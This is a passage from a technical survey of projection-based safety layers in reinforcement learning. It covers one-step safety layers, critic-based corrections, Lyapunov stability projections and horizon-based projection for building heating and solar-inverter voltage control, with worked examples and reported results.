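OptLayer needs a designer who can write down the robot's equations. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, address systems such as data-centre cooling, where operators have records of past behaviour but may lack a good model. They assume that sensors measure each quantity that has to stay within a limit, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. For each such quantity $h_i$, a small network $g_i$ learns how strongly the action affects its next value:

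$$h_i(x_{t+1}) \approx h_i(x_t) + g_i(x_t)^\top u_t .$$

The prediction is linear in the action but can depend on the state in a complicated way. Requiring each predicted quantity to stay below its limit therefore gives one linear inequality in the action per quantity. If at most one of these inequalities is active, the layer doesn't need a solver. It uses the formula for a single linear constraint to compute a correction for each inequality separately, then applies only the correction with the largest multiplier, which takes a few lines of code.

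The layer assumes that only one constraint is active at a time, which can fail in a corner where two limits meet. If the limits are $u_1 \le 1$ and $u_2 \le 1$ and the raw action is $(3,2)$, the layer corrects only the first component and returns $(1,2)$, which still breaks the second limit. Dalal and colleagues suggest treating the distance to the nearer of two walls as a single quantity, which worked in a rudimentary test with two constraints. They leave larger combinations to future work.

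They tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to follow a moving target inside a bounded region, and in the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching walls. With the layer, neither object crossed a boundary in any of ten runs per task. When the agent was instead penalized for getting near the boundary, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation, even with the best of six margins for each task. In the spaceship tasks, only the version with the layer learned a useful policy, because without it most attempts ended at a wall before the ship found the target.

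The count of zero violations excludes a preliminary phase, in which Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task to train the linear models. In this phase, an episode ended whenever the object crossed a boundary. In a real plant, they expect a conservative backup controller to take over at that point. They also reached zero with the layer's limits set inside the real ones, at 0.1 from the edge of a region of width 1 for the ball and 0.05 from each wall for the spaceship. The spaceship needs this margin because thrust changes its speed before its position, so a layer that predicts only one step ahead would otherwise brake too late.

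When the training data came from episodes that each repeated one random action, the linear models had lower prediction errors, but the safety layer built on them performed worse. Varied actions apparently matter more than low average error, since the layer has to evaluate actions that the data might otherwise not cover.

### Looking further ahead

*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2023) replaces the one-step prediction with a critic that estimates expected discounted future cost, $Q_c(x,u)$. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and an action is acceptable if $Q_c(x,u)$ is at most 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this rules out an action that is certain to cause a violation 200 steps later. Because the limit applies to an average, it still permits a small chance of a violation.

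Their Unrolling Safety Layer, or USL, works in two stages. First, the network trains with a penalty of five times the amount by which $Q_c$ exceeds 0.1. Then, whenever its raw action is still over the limit, the layer repeats the step

$$u \leftarrow u - \eta\,\frac{\nabla_u Q_c(x,u)}{\lVert \nabla_u Q_c(x,u)\rVert_\infty}, \qquad \eta = 0.05,$$

at most 20 times. The denominator is the largest component of the gradient, so no component of the action moves by more than 0.05 per step. Like FSNet, this search stops at an acceptable action that may not be the nearest one, and it can also run out of steps before it finds one.

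The table gives the percentage of unsafe steps after training, averaged over five runs. The safety layer is a version of Dalal and colleagues' method.

| Task | No constraint | Safety layer | USL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 0.6 |
| Balancing a pole | 12.9 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 48.4 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| Navigation around hazards | 5.4 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
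| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.6 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Driving in traffic | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

USL earned at least about as much reward as the safety layer on every task except navigation, where it earned 6.4 against 13.6. Both of its stages, the penalty and the correction, were necessary. On the speed-limit task, 5% of steps were unsafe with the penalty alone and 39% with the correction alone. The correction works poorly when the raw action is far from any acceptable one. USL took 2.5 milliseconds to choose an action, compared with 0.8 for the safety layer.

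Zhang and colleagues blame the safety layer's results on errors in its linear model and the fact that it looks only one step ahead. The test also put the layer at a disadvantage, because Dalal and colleagues' method predicts smoothly changing quantities such as distance, and here it received a cost that stays at 0 until a violation has happened. According to *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), which describes the software behind the comparison, this version also learns its linear model alongside the policy instead of beforehand. So the table doesn't contradict the zero violations reported in 2018, but it shows how much that result depended on informative measurements.

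*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* combines a longer view with the closed formula. Its critic estimates whether a four-legged robot will stay upright for the next $H$ steps, and a linear approximation of this estimate gives one constraint $a^\top u \ge c$. The correction is

$$u^\star = \hat u + \frac{\max(0,\, c - a^\top \hat u)}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda_s}\,a ,$$

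where $\sigma$ measures the disagreement among five copies of the critic and $\lambda_s$ is a fixed weight. If the copies agree, this is the ordinary projection. If they disagree, the correction stops short of the limit, so the layer intervenes less just when its prediction is least reliable. To compensate, the method gives more weight to the most pessimistic copies when it estimates safety.

In simulation, the robot stayed upright more often with this method, both when pushed and on uneven ground, than with ordinary training or a learned constraint that looks one step ahead. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and the layer often restricted actions too much.

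### Robot limits in 2026

Closed formulas are also being used again for physical limits like OptLayer's. *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (Bagci, Bi and colleagues, 2026) limits the contact force of a simulated arm that assembles parts. The arm's low-level controller behaves like a spring that pulls the gripper towards a target position, so its known settings determine how much force each action will produce. The projection layer divides the force limit among the three directions of movement, so it can project an action by clipping the movement in each direction.

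This simplicity restricts the robot more than the force limit requires. For a 5-newton limit on inserting a peg, Bagci and colleagues reserve 0.78 newtons for the difference between modelled and measured force. To keep the combined force within the remaining 4.22 newtons, they allow the same maximum of 2.43 newtons in each direction. A robot that only needs to push straight down can therefore use less than half of the permitted force. Even so, the arm completed the task within the limit in 97.6% of attempts at inserting pegs, 92.4% at meshing gears and 89.9% at threading nuts. Using the layer during training, and not just afterwards, raised the figures for gears and nuts by 37.8 and 42.3 percentage points. Like OptLayer's second strategy, the method stores each raw action with the outcome of the projected one.

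Correcting actions without adapting the policy can make tasks succeed less often. *SAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated three carriers moving a shared load through narrow passages. Adding an exact projection to a standard training method cut collisions by 98.5% but lowered the success rate from 67.3% to 59.3%. *SAGE* then kept the exact projection for execution but passed the training gradient through a softened version, which stops slightly short of the limit and so preserves some of the gradient that the exact projection removes. With this change alone, the success rate averaged about 68%.

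*ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies position and speed limits to large pretrained robot models that learn by imitating demonstrations. Although all the demonstrations respected the limits, one model broke the position limits in about half of its steps and another in more than three quarters. The paper adds a layer that shortens each update to a planned movement until it fits the limits, keeping its direction. With this layer, every step met the limits. For an update of $(2,1)$ from the origin and the limit $u_1 + u_2 \le 2$, the layer gives $(1.33, 0.67)$, while the projection would give $(1.5, 0.5)$. Blocking the gradient through the shortening factor during training reduced success at placing a shoe from 98% to 3%, but at placing a cup only from 97% to 95%. The shoe task had speed limits that changed with the robot's position, while the cup task had only fixed position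 limits.

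## How is stability enforced by projection?

Limiting individual actions doesn't ensure that a system settles at its target. Control engineers can prove that many systems will, even under the worst disturbance in a known range, but their proofs usually require a simple controller whose action is a fixed matrix times the state. Donti and colleagues reuse the proof for such a controller and let a neural network choose the actions.

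### From a linear controller to a safe action set

They describe the system as

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu + Gw, \qquad \lVert w \rVert \le \lVert Cx + Du \rVert ,$$

where $w$ covers outside disturbances and everything the linear model gets wrong. Because $w$ can depend on the state in any way that respects the bound, many nonlinear systems fit this form. *Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes a policy with projection layers of this kind as limited to linear systems, which is too narrow.

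Before training, the designer looks for a linear controller $u = Kx$ and a Lyapunov function $V(x) = x^\top P x$ that falls at rate $\alpha$ under every allowed disturbance. This condition multiplies the unknowns $K$ and $P$ together, which makes it awkward to solve directly. With $S = P^{-1}$ and $Y = KS$, it becomes a *linear matrix inequality*,

$$
\begin{bmatrix} AS + SA^\top + BY + Y^\top B^\top + \alpha S + \mu GG^\top & SC^\top + Y^\top D^\top \\ CS + DY & -\mu I \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 ,
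$$

with $S$ positive definite and $\mu > 0$. The symbol $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalues. Standard solvers can find such an $S$ and $Y$ if they exist, and Donti and colleagues choose the solution with the lowest cost for the linear controller.

Now let the network propose any action $u$. The Lyapunov function changes at the rate

$$\dot V = 2x^\top P(Ax + Bu) + 2x^\top P G w .$$

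The worst disturbance points in the direction of $G^\top P x$ and is as long as the bound allows. An action is therefore safe in state $x$ if

$$2x^\top P(Ax + Bu) + 2\lVert G^\top P x \rVert \, \lVert Cx + Du \rVert \le -\alpha\, x^\top P x .$$

The left-hand side is a linear function of $u$ plus a multiple of a vector's length, and both are convex, so the safe actions form a convex set. The set is never empty, because the matrix inequality ensures that it contains $Kx$ in every state. If $D = 0$, the disturbance bound doesn't depend on the action, and the condition becomes a single linear inequality with a closed formula for the projection. Otherwise, the set can have a curved boundary, and the layer needs a solver.

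As a made-up example, let $y$ be a drone's height above its target in metres, with $\ddot y = u + w$, where $u$ is the action and $w$ is a gust of magnitude at most $0.5|y|$. Take $V = y^2 + y\dot y + \dot y^2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The linear controller $u = -2y - 3\dot y$ then meets the condition everywhere. If the drone is at rest one metre too high, $V = 1$ and $\dot V = u + w$. The worst gust is $0.5$, so every action $u \le -1$ is safe. The linear controller would output $-2$, while the layer would change a raw action of $-0.4$ to $-1$. If the drone is at the same height but already descending at 0.5 m/s, $V$ falls fast enough under any action, so the layer leaves the raw action unchanged.

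### Why the condition needs no planning horizon

The layer checks only the current state, but its guarantee lasts indefinitely because each state the system moves to also has a safe action. The system therefore can't reach a dead end the way the drone did when it flew too far from its charger.

In the example, $V$ starts at 1 and shrinks at least exponentially, to at most $e^{-5} \approx 0.007$ after ten seconds. Since $V$ is never less than $0.75y^2$, the drone is then within 10 cm of its target. This holds for any network weights, including the random initial ones. The designer has already looked ahead by finding a $P$ that works in every state.

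### Results in five simulated systems

Donti and colleagues add the network's output to $Kx$ and project the sum. They trained this policy both with a planner that uses the true dynamics and with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that was given only the disturbance bounds. They ran experiments on five systems: two sets of randomly generated equations, a cart balancing a pole, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, and a small power grid. The loss sums squared deviations from the equilibrium and squared actions over 200 time steps.

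Each policy was also tested against disturbances chosen by a separate network. Every ten steps, this network was re-optimised to maximise the policy's loss over the next 40 steps while keeping the disturbances within the allowed bound. Each entry in the table gives the ordinary loss, then the loss under attack.

| System | PPO without projection | Robust linear controller | Planner with projection | PPO with projection |
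|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, $D = 0$ | 21; unstable | 253; 1,009 | 69; 1,111 | 33; 2,321 |
| Random, $D \ne 0$ | 82; unstable | 199; 1,900 | 69; 1,855 | 80; 1,669 |
| Cart-pole | 7.2; 172.1 | 10.2; 42.2 | 9.7; 50.0 | 8.4; 16.3 |
| Quadrotor | 7.7; 137.6 | 13.8; 64.8 | 11.0; 25.7 | 8.3; 26.5 |
| Power grid | 0.61; unstable | 0.73; 0.99 | 0.61; 7.68 | 0.61; 8.91 |

Under ordinary conditions, both projected policies beat the robust linear controller on every system. On the first system, PPO with projection reduced the loss from 253 to 33. Under attack, every projected policy remained stable, while PPO without projection became unstable early in training on three systems.

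A stable policy can still have a high loss under attack. PPO with projection had more than twice the linear controller's loss on the first system and nine times its loss on the power grid, though it had a lower loss on the other three. In the drone example, when the drone is at rest one metre too high, the linear controller makes $V$ fall by 1.5 per second under the worst gust. A network that has learned to save effort may choose the weakest safe action, which makes $V$ fall by only 0.5 per second. Both policies are stable, but the network's takes longer to recover.

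The closed formula added little computation. On the first system, running PPO for 50 episodes took 0.94 seconds with projection and 0.84 without. On the second, where the layer needed a solver, it took 25 seconds with projection and 0.83 without, and projection increased training time from under two hours to about 19. A conventional robust controller that solves new matrix inequalities as the state changes took almost 14 minutes for the same 50 episodes.

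### What the guarantee depends on

The stability proof holds only if the disturbance stays within the assumed bound. For the cart-pole and the quadrotor, $w$ includes the error from replacing the true equations with linear ones, which grows away from the equilibrium. Donti and colleagues fitted the cart-pole's bound for pole angles up to 0.2 radians (about 11°) and forces up to 10 newtons. They checked it on a grid of 50 values per variable, so the disturbance could slightly exceed the bound between those points. For the power grid, they drew $C$ at random, so that experiment doesn't show whether a usable bound exists for a real power grid.

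A run also has to stay where the bound holds, which it does if it starts in a set $V(x) \le v$ that fits inside the region where the linearisation is accurate. Donti and colleagues chose this region by running an ordinary linear controller from 50 starting states and enclosing every state it reached, a method they describe as approximate. The layer doesn't limit the size of an action, although the cart-pole's bound assumes a limit.

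The proof assumes that the controller reacts continuously, but a real controller holds each action for a short time. Suppose the example drone is one metre too high and descending at 0.5 m/s, a state where every action is safe. An upward acceleration of 20 m/s², held for 0.05 seconds, would leave it rising at 0.5 m/s and increase $V$ from 0.75 to 1.75. Donti and colleagues therefore chose short time steps for each system.

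Donti and colleagues also cover disturbances that don't fit this bound but have finite total energy $\int \lVert w \rVert^2 dt$. For these they derive another convex set of actions, an ellipsoid, which guarantees that the total loss is at most a chosen multiple of this energy plus a constant that depends on the starting state. In a test with random equations, PPO with this projection had a loss of 125, compared with 165 for the robust linear controller. Under attack, their losses were 158 and 206.

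None of these conditions mentions obstacles. In the example, $V \le 1$ only keeps the drone within about 1.15 metres of its target height.

### Adding limits on motors and tilt

The other limits can be added to the same projection, but they may rule out $Kx$. When the example drone is at rest three metres too high, it must accelerate downwards at 3 m/s² or more, so it has no safe action if its motors can manage only 2 m/s².

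*Stability Enhancement in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Control Lyapunov Function* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the motor limits and therefore restricts its guarantee to starting states in a "safe energy ball", a set $V < V_0$ in which the available actions can always make $V$ fall fast enough. Outside this set, the optimisation can violate the stability condition, at a very high penalty, so it still returns an action.

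They also replace the fixed disturbance bound with feedback. The controller compares the predicted and actual fall in $V$ and requires a faster fall if $V$ fell less than predicted. The designer then doesn't have to estimate a worst case, but the controller can react only after an error has occurred. In simulation, this adjustment clearly reduced the cost on a two-dimensional test system, but reduced it less for a satellite that had to point in a given direction.

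*CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi et al., 2026) combines stability with tilt limits for a simulated quadrotor. Its layer corrects the torque so that $\dot V \le -cV$, for a chosen rate $c$, and the predicted roll and pitch stay within 60°. These conditions amount to five linear inequalities in three torque components, so at most three independent ones can determine the answer. The layer tries all 26 combinations of up to three inequalities and keeps the torque nearest the original that satisfies all five. This is fast enough for training in 4,096 simulations at once.

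Most of the gain in accuracy came from the tilt limits. On the training path, the average sideways error was 15.7 cm for PPO alone, 8.1 cm with tilt limits alone, and 6.9 cm with the full layer. On two unfamiliar paths, the full layer was slightly less accurate than tilt limits alone, although Cesareo and colleagues found that it damped oscillations faster.

The layer prevented tilt violations on the training path, but not when the drone started far from it. In that test the roll angle reached 99.9° with the full layer and 68.7° with tilt limits alone. This may be partly due to the choice of $V$, which adds the squared tilt error and the squared rotation speed but has no term that multiplies the two. If the drone is tilted but not rotating, $\dot V$ is zero whatever the torque, so no torque can satisfy the condition. If it rotates slowly, the required torque can be very large, and the optimisation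 includes no torque limit. The solver found a solution in every test, but the motors may not have been able to produce the torque. Donti and colleagues avoid this problem because their $P$ comes with a linear controller, which guarantees that a suitable action exists. In the drone example, the term $y\dot y$ ensures this.

This $V$ also pulls the quadrotor towards level flight, even when the path requires it to tilt. Cesareo and colleagues give these needless corrections as a reason to learn a Lyapunov function suited to the task.

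They also tried enforcing the conditions one after another. This version shrank the torque until the Lyapunov condition held, which left the drone with almost no torque when it was far off course. Its error on a circular path was 35 cm, compared with 4 cm for the joint projection. Projecting in sequence can fail even when each projection is exact. *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (Osinenko, 2026) gives an example with two numbers that must be non-negative and sum to at most 1. The point $(-1, 2)$ satisfies the limit on the sum, but replacing the negative value with zero gives $(0, 2)$, which violates it. A joint projection gives $(0, 1)$, which satisfies both conditions.

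### Learning the Lyapunov function

Many nonlinear systems have no known suitable Lyapunov function. Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, learn one, $V$, together with the controller. Their network's structure makes $V$ zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, so only its decrease remains to be enforced.

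They project the system's motion instead of its action. If $F(x)$ is the velocity of the state under the current controller and $q$ the direction in which $V$ rises fastest, the projected velocity is

$$\hat F(x) = F(x) - \max\big(0,\; q^\top F(x) + \omega(x)\big)\, q ,$$

where $\omega(x) > 0$ sets the required decrease. A system that moved this way would be stable, but the real one can't simply adopt the new velocity, because its motors may not be able to produce it. Training therefore reduces the gap between $F$ and $\hat F$.

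Pauli and Barreau prove that the real system converges from every starting state if the gap is smaller than $\omega(x)$ everywhere outside a neighbourhood of the equilibrium where the controller is already known to work. The designer has to verify this condition after training. They tested two systems, each with two state variables. A numerical search found no state in which the learned $V$ failed as a Lyapunov function, but they point out that such a search is not a proof.

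Osinenko uses the critic itself as the Lyapunov function and keeps adjusting its parameters $\theta$ while the system runs. Its value then changes with both the state and the parameters:

$$\dot V = \nabla_x V^\top \dot x + \nabla_\theta V^\top \dot\theta .$$

If the state moves in a bad direction, changing the parameters $\theta$ can still make $V$ fall. The method projects the planned parameter change onto the set of changes that make $V$ fall and keep $\theta$ within fixed bounds. Without these bounds, the critic could lower its estimates even if the system got no closer to its target.

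A parameter change that makes $V$ fall doesn't always exist. Osinenko's counterexample is the system $\dot x = x + u$ with $V = \theta x^2$, $u = -2\theta x$ and $\theta$ between 0.1 and 1. The controller stabilises the system at $\theta = 0.75$, but at $\theta = 0.1$ the state moves away from zero. Only a further decrease in $\theta$ could then make $V$ fall, and the lower bound forbids it. On a simulated cart-pole, the method passed its stabilisation tests from all 600 sampled starting states. It needed less computation than a controller that plans ahead using the full nonlinear model, but had a higher cost and took longer to settle.

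### Projecting the controller

A network can also output a linear controller with a proof, which is useful when a designer needs controllers for many related systems, such as an arm that carries different loads. *LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) trains a network that maps the system's matrices to a candidate linear controller and an ellipsoid that the state should never leave. A projection layer then moves this pair towards the nearest one that satisfies a linear matrix inequality. The layer uses the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, as in Πnet, and alternates between solving linear equations and replacing a matrix's negative eigenvalues with zero.

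On systems more unstable than those in training, a network trained only with penalties produced an unstable controller in 56.7% of cases. With 1,000 iterations of Tang and colleagues' projection layer, none of the controllers were unstable. However, 3.4% of the answers still violated the matrix inequality after 4,000 iterations. Those controllers were stable, but the inequality could not be used to prove that the state would stay in the ellipsoid. The layer took 2.6 milliseconds per system, while a conventional solver took 5.1 and had no violations. For systems this small, the layer therefore saves little time and leaves some controllers without that proof.

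Cao and colleagues apply the same idea to a neural policy by projecting its weight updates, so the finished policy needs no projection layer. Their backup controller comes with a Lyapunov function, and each new policy must decrease that function by at least a fixed fraction of the decrease the backup achieves. The theorem guarantees that the system still converges if this condition holds in every state of a region that the system never leaves, but the algorithm tests the condition only in selected scenarios.

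### Stability without a Lyapunov function

In *Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) control a battery that helps keep a power grid at 50 Hz. The electronics that connect the battery to the grid start to oscillate at some combinations of voltage and current. The manufacturer's internal settings for these electronics may be unknown, so the researchers trained a neural network on 18,081 labelled samples to recognise stable combinations. The stable region isn't convex, and the projection layer searches for the nearest stable point by testing a limited number of directions at different distances.

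In simulation, the grid's frequency deviated by up to 0.73 Hz without the battery, 0.40 Hz with an unrestricted battery and 0.44 Hz with the projection. In hardware tests, the unprojected operating points produced distorted, oscillating currents, while the system ran smoothly at the projected ones. Liu and colleagues describe this as guaranteed stability, but their classifier misclassified 0.36% of validation samples. Their stability test also considers each operating point separately, so it doesn't prove that the system remains stable as the controller moves between points.

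Other methods build stability into the network, so they don't need projection to enforce it. In *React to Surprises* (2025), every setting of the weights gives a stable system, so ordinary gradient training can't produce an unstable policy. *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) also gets stability from the network's structure, and uses a closed-form projection only to keep the actions within their limits.

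## How are constraints enforced over a planning horizon?

A stability condition can constrain one moment at a time because the designer has already found a Lyapunov function that accounts for the future. But an office that cools overnight has to be warm when people arrive, so its controller must start heating well before any limit applies. Chen and colleagues handle such deadlines with PROF (short for "projected feasibility"), which projects a whole plan.

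At each step, the network proposes $T$ actions, and the projection layer moves them to the nearest plan that meets the limits according to an approximate model and a forecast. The controller carries out only the first action and then plans again.

Control engineers use the same pattern in *model predictive control* (MPC), which picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. PROF uses the model only to determine which plans are allowed, and the network has to learn which of them has a low cost.

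### From a deadline to a limit on heating

As an example, let $x$ be the number of degrees by which a room is warmer than the air outside, and suppose that

$$x' = 0.8x + u, \qquad 0 \le u \le 3 .$$

In each step, a fifth of the temperature difference leaks away and the heating adds $u$. The room starts at $x = 10$ and has to reach at least 12 after three steps, when people arrive. Applying the rule three times gives

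$$x_3 = 0.512 \cdot 10 + 0.64u_0 + 0.8u_1 + u_2 ,$$

so the temperature limit becomes a linear inequality on the plan:

$$0.64u_0 + 0.8u_1 + u_2 \ge 6.88 .$$

Early heating contributes less because some of the heat escapes before the deadline. With full heating in the last two steps, $0.8u_1 + u_2$ is 5.4, so the first step must contribute the remaining 1.48. The first action must therefore be at least $1.48/0.64 \approx 2.31$.

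Suppose the network proposes no heating, $(0,0,0)$. The formula for a single linear constraint would give $(2.15, 2.69, 3.36)$, which exceeds the heater's limit of 3 in the last step. Clipping that action to 3 would leave the room at 11.64, just short of the target of 12. The quadratic program accounts for all the limits at once and gives about $(2.37, 2.96, 3.00)$. The controller applies 2.37, and the room warms to 10.37. Even if the network keeps proposing no heating, the next two projections give 2.96 and 3.00, and the room reaches 12 on time.

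A one-step check would allow the heater to stay off now, because no limit applies to the next temperature. The room would then cool to 8, and full heating in the remaining two steps could raise it only to 10.52, so it would miss the target.

The nearest plan does not always use the least heating. The plan that meets the deadline with the least heating, $(2.31, 3, 3)$, heats as late as possible and uses 8.31 units in total, compared with 8.32 for the projected plan. The gap is tiny because the deadline leaves little slack, but it can be larger when there is more.

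The controller executes only the first action, but the network's proposals for later steps affect that action. If the network raises its proposal for the second step from 0 to 0.1, the first projected action falls by about 0.05, because the plan now needs less early heat. Differentiating through the projection captures this dependence.

The same calculation works for any linear model $x_{i+1} = Ax_i + B_u u_i + B_d w_i$, where $w_i$ is the disturbance. The state after $j$ steps is

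$$x_{k+j} = A^j x_k + \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} A^{j-1-i}\big(B_u u_{k+i} + B_d \hat w_{k+i}\big),$$

where $\hat w$ denotes a forecast. Everything on the right except the actions is measured or predicted, so each limit on a future temperature is a linear inequality on the plan. For an office with a twelve-step horizon, upper and lower limits on twelve room temperatures and twelve water temperatures give 48 inequalities in twelve unknowns. The set of plans that meets them is convex. With a nonlinear model it generally isn't, which is why PROF uses a linear approximation.

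### Heating an office

Chen and colleagues tested PROF on a detailed simulation of a 600 m² space at Carnegie Mellon University. Its heating water could range from 20 °C to 65 °C. They fitted the linear model to data from an ordinary controller, and its typical error on new data was 0.14 °C.

PROF first trained the network to imitate a controller that heats in proportion to how far the room is below its target temperature. It then continued training with PPO in a simulated building, using the weather from January to March 2017 and updating the network every four days. The training objective also penalised the distance between the raw and the projected plan.

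The ordinary controller turned on the heating only when the occupied period began, so the rooms were too cold in the mornings. PROF preheated them from its first days of operation, although the network had not been trained on any examples of preheating. The projection produced this behaviour, as in the worked example. After a month of training, PROF kept the temperature near the lower limit. Gnu-RL, a learning controller from 2019, kept it near the middle of the allowed range and used more energy.

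The table includes two versions of PROF with part of the training removed, but both still project every plan. "Dissatisfied" is a standard estimate of the share of people who would find the room uncomfortable.

| Controller | Heating demand (kW) | Dissatisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Building's existing controller | 43,709 | 9.45 |
| Ordinary controller that PROF imitated | 35,792 | 9.71 |
| Gnu-RL | 34,687 | 9.56 |
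| Projection, no further training | 37,938 | 8.55 |
| Projection, no gradients through it | 36,068 ± 2,187 | 9.18 ± 0.67 |
| PROF | 33,271 ± 1,862 | 9.68 ± 0.48 |

Passing gradients through the layer reduced heating demand by about 8%, but the comparison uses five random seeds and the ranges overlap. If the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. PROF's 4% advantage over Gnu-RL is smaller than the spread in PROF's own results. Some of the savings also come from cooler rooms, as the higher share of dissatisfied people shows. The comfort range allows this because its designers aimed to keep that share at or below 10%.

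PROF still let the temperature fall below the comfort range on some cold mornings, when even three hours of full heating could not warm the rooms enough. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer horizon could help. In the worked example, a room that starts at $x = 9$ reaches only 11.93 after three steps of full heating, but it could reach 12.54 if heating started one step earlier. However, a longer horizon makes the projection larger and depends on forecasts further ahead. No finite horizon by itself guarantees that the constraints will hold in later steps.

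The comfort results come from a simulation, but some evidence suggests that a simple model can be good enough in a real building. In a 2020 experiment in an occupied house, Chen and other colleagues projected actions using an approximate linear model, which kept the temperature within its limits. They did not train a network through that projection.

### Solar power on a local grid

The second application is rooftop solar power. When solar panels feed more power into a local grid than the neighbourhood uses, the voltage rises and can exceed its limit. Each solar system has an inverter, which converts the panels' output for the grid. The inverter can lower the voltage by delivering less power (*curtailment*), which wastes solar energy. It can also change its *reactive power*, which affects the voltage without delivering energy on average.

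For inverter $i$, let $p_i$ be the power delivered and $q_i$ the reactive power. Both must respect the inverter's capacity $s_i$, and the panels can't deliver more than the available sunlight provides:

$$0 \le p_i \le p_i^{\text{available}}, \qquad p_i^2 + q_i^2 \le s_i^2 .$$

The voltage everywhere in the grid must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value. Each voltage depends on all the inverters, so correcting them separately would not be enough. The exact equations are nonlinear, and Chen and colleagues replace them with

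$$v \approx \bar v + R(p - \bar p) + B(q - \bar q),$$

where the bars mark a reference point and the matrices $R$ and $B$ describe how strongly each inverter affects each voltage. The error of this approximation has a known bound. Tightening the voltage limits by that bound ensures that the real voltages stay within the original limits.

The extra margin wastes some solar power. Suppose that two systems can each deliver 1 unit and the highest voltage is $1.03 + 0.01p_1 + 0.02p_2$. If the approximation can be off by 0.005, the layer has to use a limit of 1.045 instead of 1.05. It would change a proposal of $(1,1)$ to $(0.7, 0.4)$, which wastes 0.9 units. The best choice under the tightened limit is $(1, 0.25)$, which wastes 0.75 units, so the network can improve by learning to propose it. An exact model would also allow $(1, 0.5)$, which wastes only 0.5 units.

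Chen and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 37 connection points and 21 solar systems, using a week of one-second data from a neighbourhood in California. PROF kept voltages within their limits in all 604,800 time steps, although its neural network started with random weights. Under the standard rule, which adjusts each inverter's reactive power according to its local voltage, the voltage was too high 22.3% of the time, or about 37 hours, mostly around noon.

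PROF kept its perfect record by curtailing some solar power, which the standard rule never does. It curtailed a lot on the first morning, but after a day of learning its results nearly matched the best possible under the linearised model. A controller that solved the exact equations curtailed less, but took 1.02 seconds per decision on a laptop, which is too slow for one-second control. PROF's network took 4.5 milliseconds and its projection took 8.6 milliseconds.

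In the grid study, the layer projects the inverter settings for one time step at a time, because the modeled voltage depends on the power flowing at that moment and not on earlier actions. The study therefore doesn't test planning over a horizon. Unlike the building constraints, which link different times, the grid constraints link different places.

The grid controller also doesn't learn by trial and error. Training differentiates the wasted power through the linearised grid model to find how each setting affects it. Chen and colleagues describe PROF in general as using the approximate model only to construct the constraints, which is true of the building study but not of this one. The grid results are good evidence that a projection can enforce voltage limits, but they don't show how well reinforcement learning works with one.

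### Buildings in 2025 and 2026

The lack of guarantees is still an obstacle for learned building controllers, according to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air conditioning control that lists projection among the proposed remedies. Most recent methods, however, keep only part of PROF's design. Some project actions but look only one step ahead, while others plan further ahead but enforce the limits without projection.

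Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, project one step ahead. Their controller has to work in buildings it has never seen, and sets the airflow and heating of each zone every five minutes. They predict a zone's next temperature with

$$T' = \frac{T + d + \gamma(GT_s + H)}{1 + \gamma G},$$

where $G$ is the airflow, $T_s$ the temperature of the supplied air, $H$ the heat added in the zone, $d$ the drift without any control, and $\gamma$ the zone's sensitivity. They estimate $d$ and $\gamma$ while the building runs. The formula is nonlinear in $G$, but multiplying both sides by $1 + \gamma G$ turns a limit on $T'$ into a linear inequality in $G$ and $H$. The safe actions for each zone therefore form a polygon, and the projection is easy to compute.

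With a horizon of one step, the projection can't discover that it should preheat a building. Fixed rules handle the morning warm-up instead.

The table compares PPO trained with the projection as part of the environment with PPO trained under two kinds of penalty. Each entry gives the total loss, which combines comfort, energy cost and carbon emissions, followed by the part due to discomfort. Both are in thousandths per step, and lower is better.

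| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian penalty | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3; 21.9 | 93.2; 21.3 | 61.4; 0.14 |
| 400,000 | 49.9; 5.7 | 46.6; 2.2 | 43.7; 0.10 |
| 1.2 million | 48.7; 10.1 | 37.8; 0.6 | 40.0; 0.12 |
| 3 million | 47.1; 21.2 | 28.0; 1.6 | 57.2; 0.13 |

The projection kept discomfort low from the start. The penalised learners first had to learn the penalty for discomfort, and after 50,000 steps their discomfort was about 150 times as high. With long training, the Lagrangian learner reached the lowest total loss, while the projected learner got worse: its energy use and emissions rose, though its comfort stayed the same. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues have not identified the cause. The last two rows average only two runs per method, but the projected learner got worse in both of its runs.

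The same study compares hard limits and penalties in MPC without learning. A penalty tuned on the training buildings did as well as a hard limit on those buildings, but it was 3.9% worse on 48 new ones, because the cost of keeping people comfortable varies with the building and the climate. This supports the objection that a designer can't choose a penalty from the temperature limit alone. However, allowing some discomfort would have scored better than a hard limit if the scoring had given comfort less than about a quarter of its actual weight.

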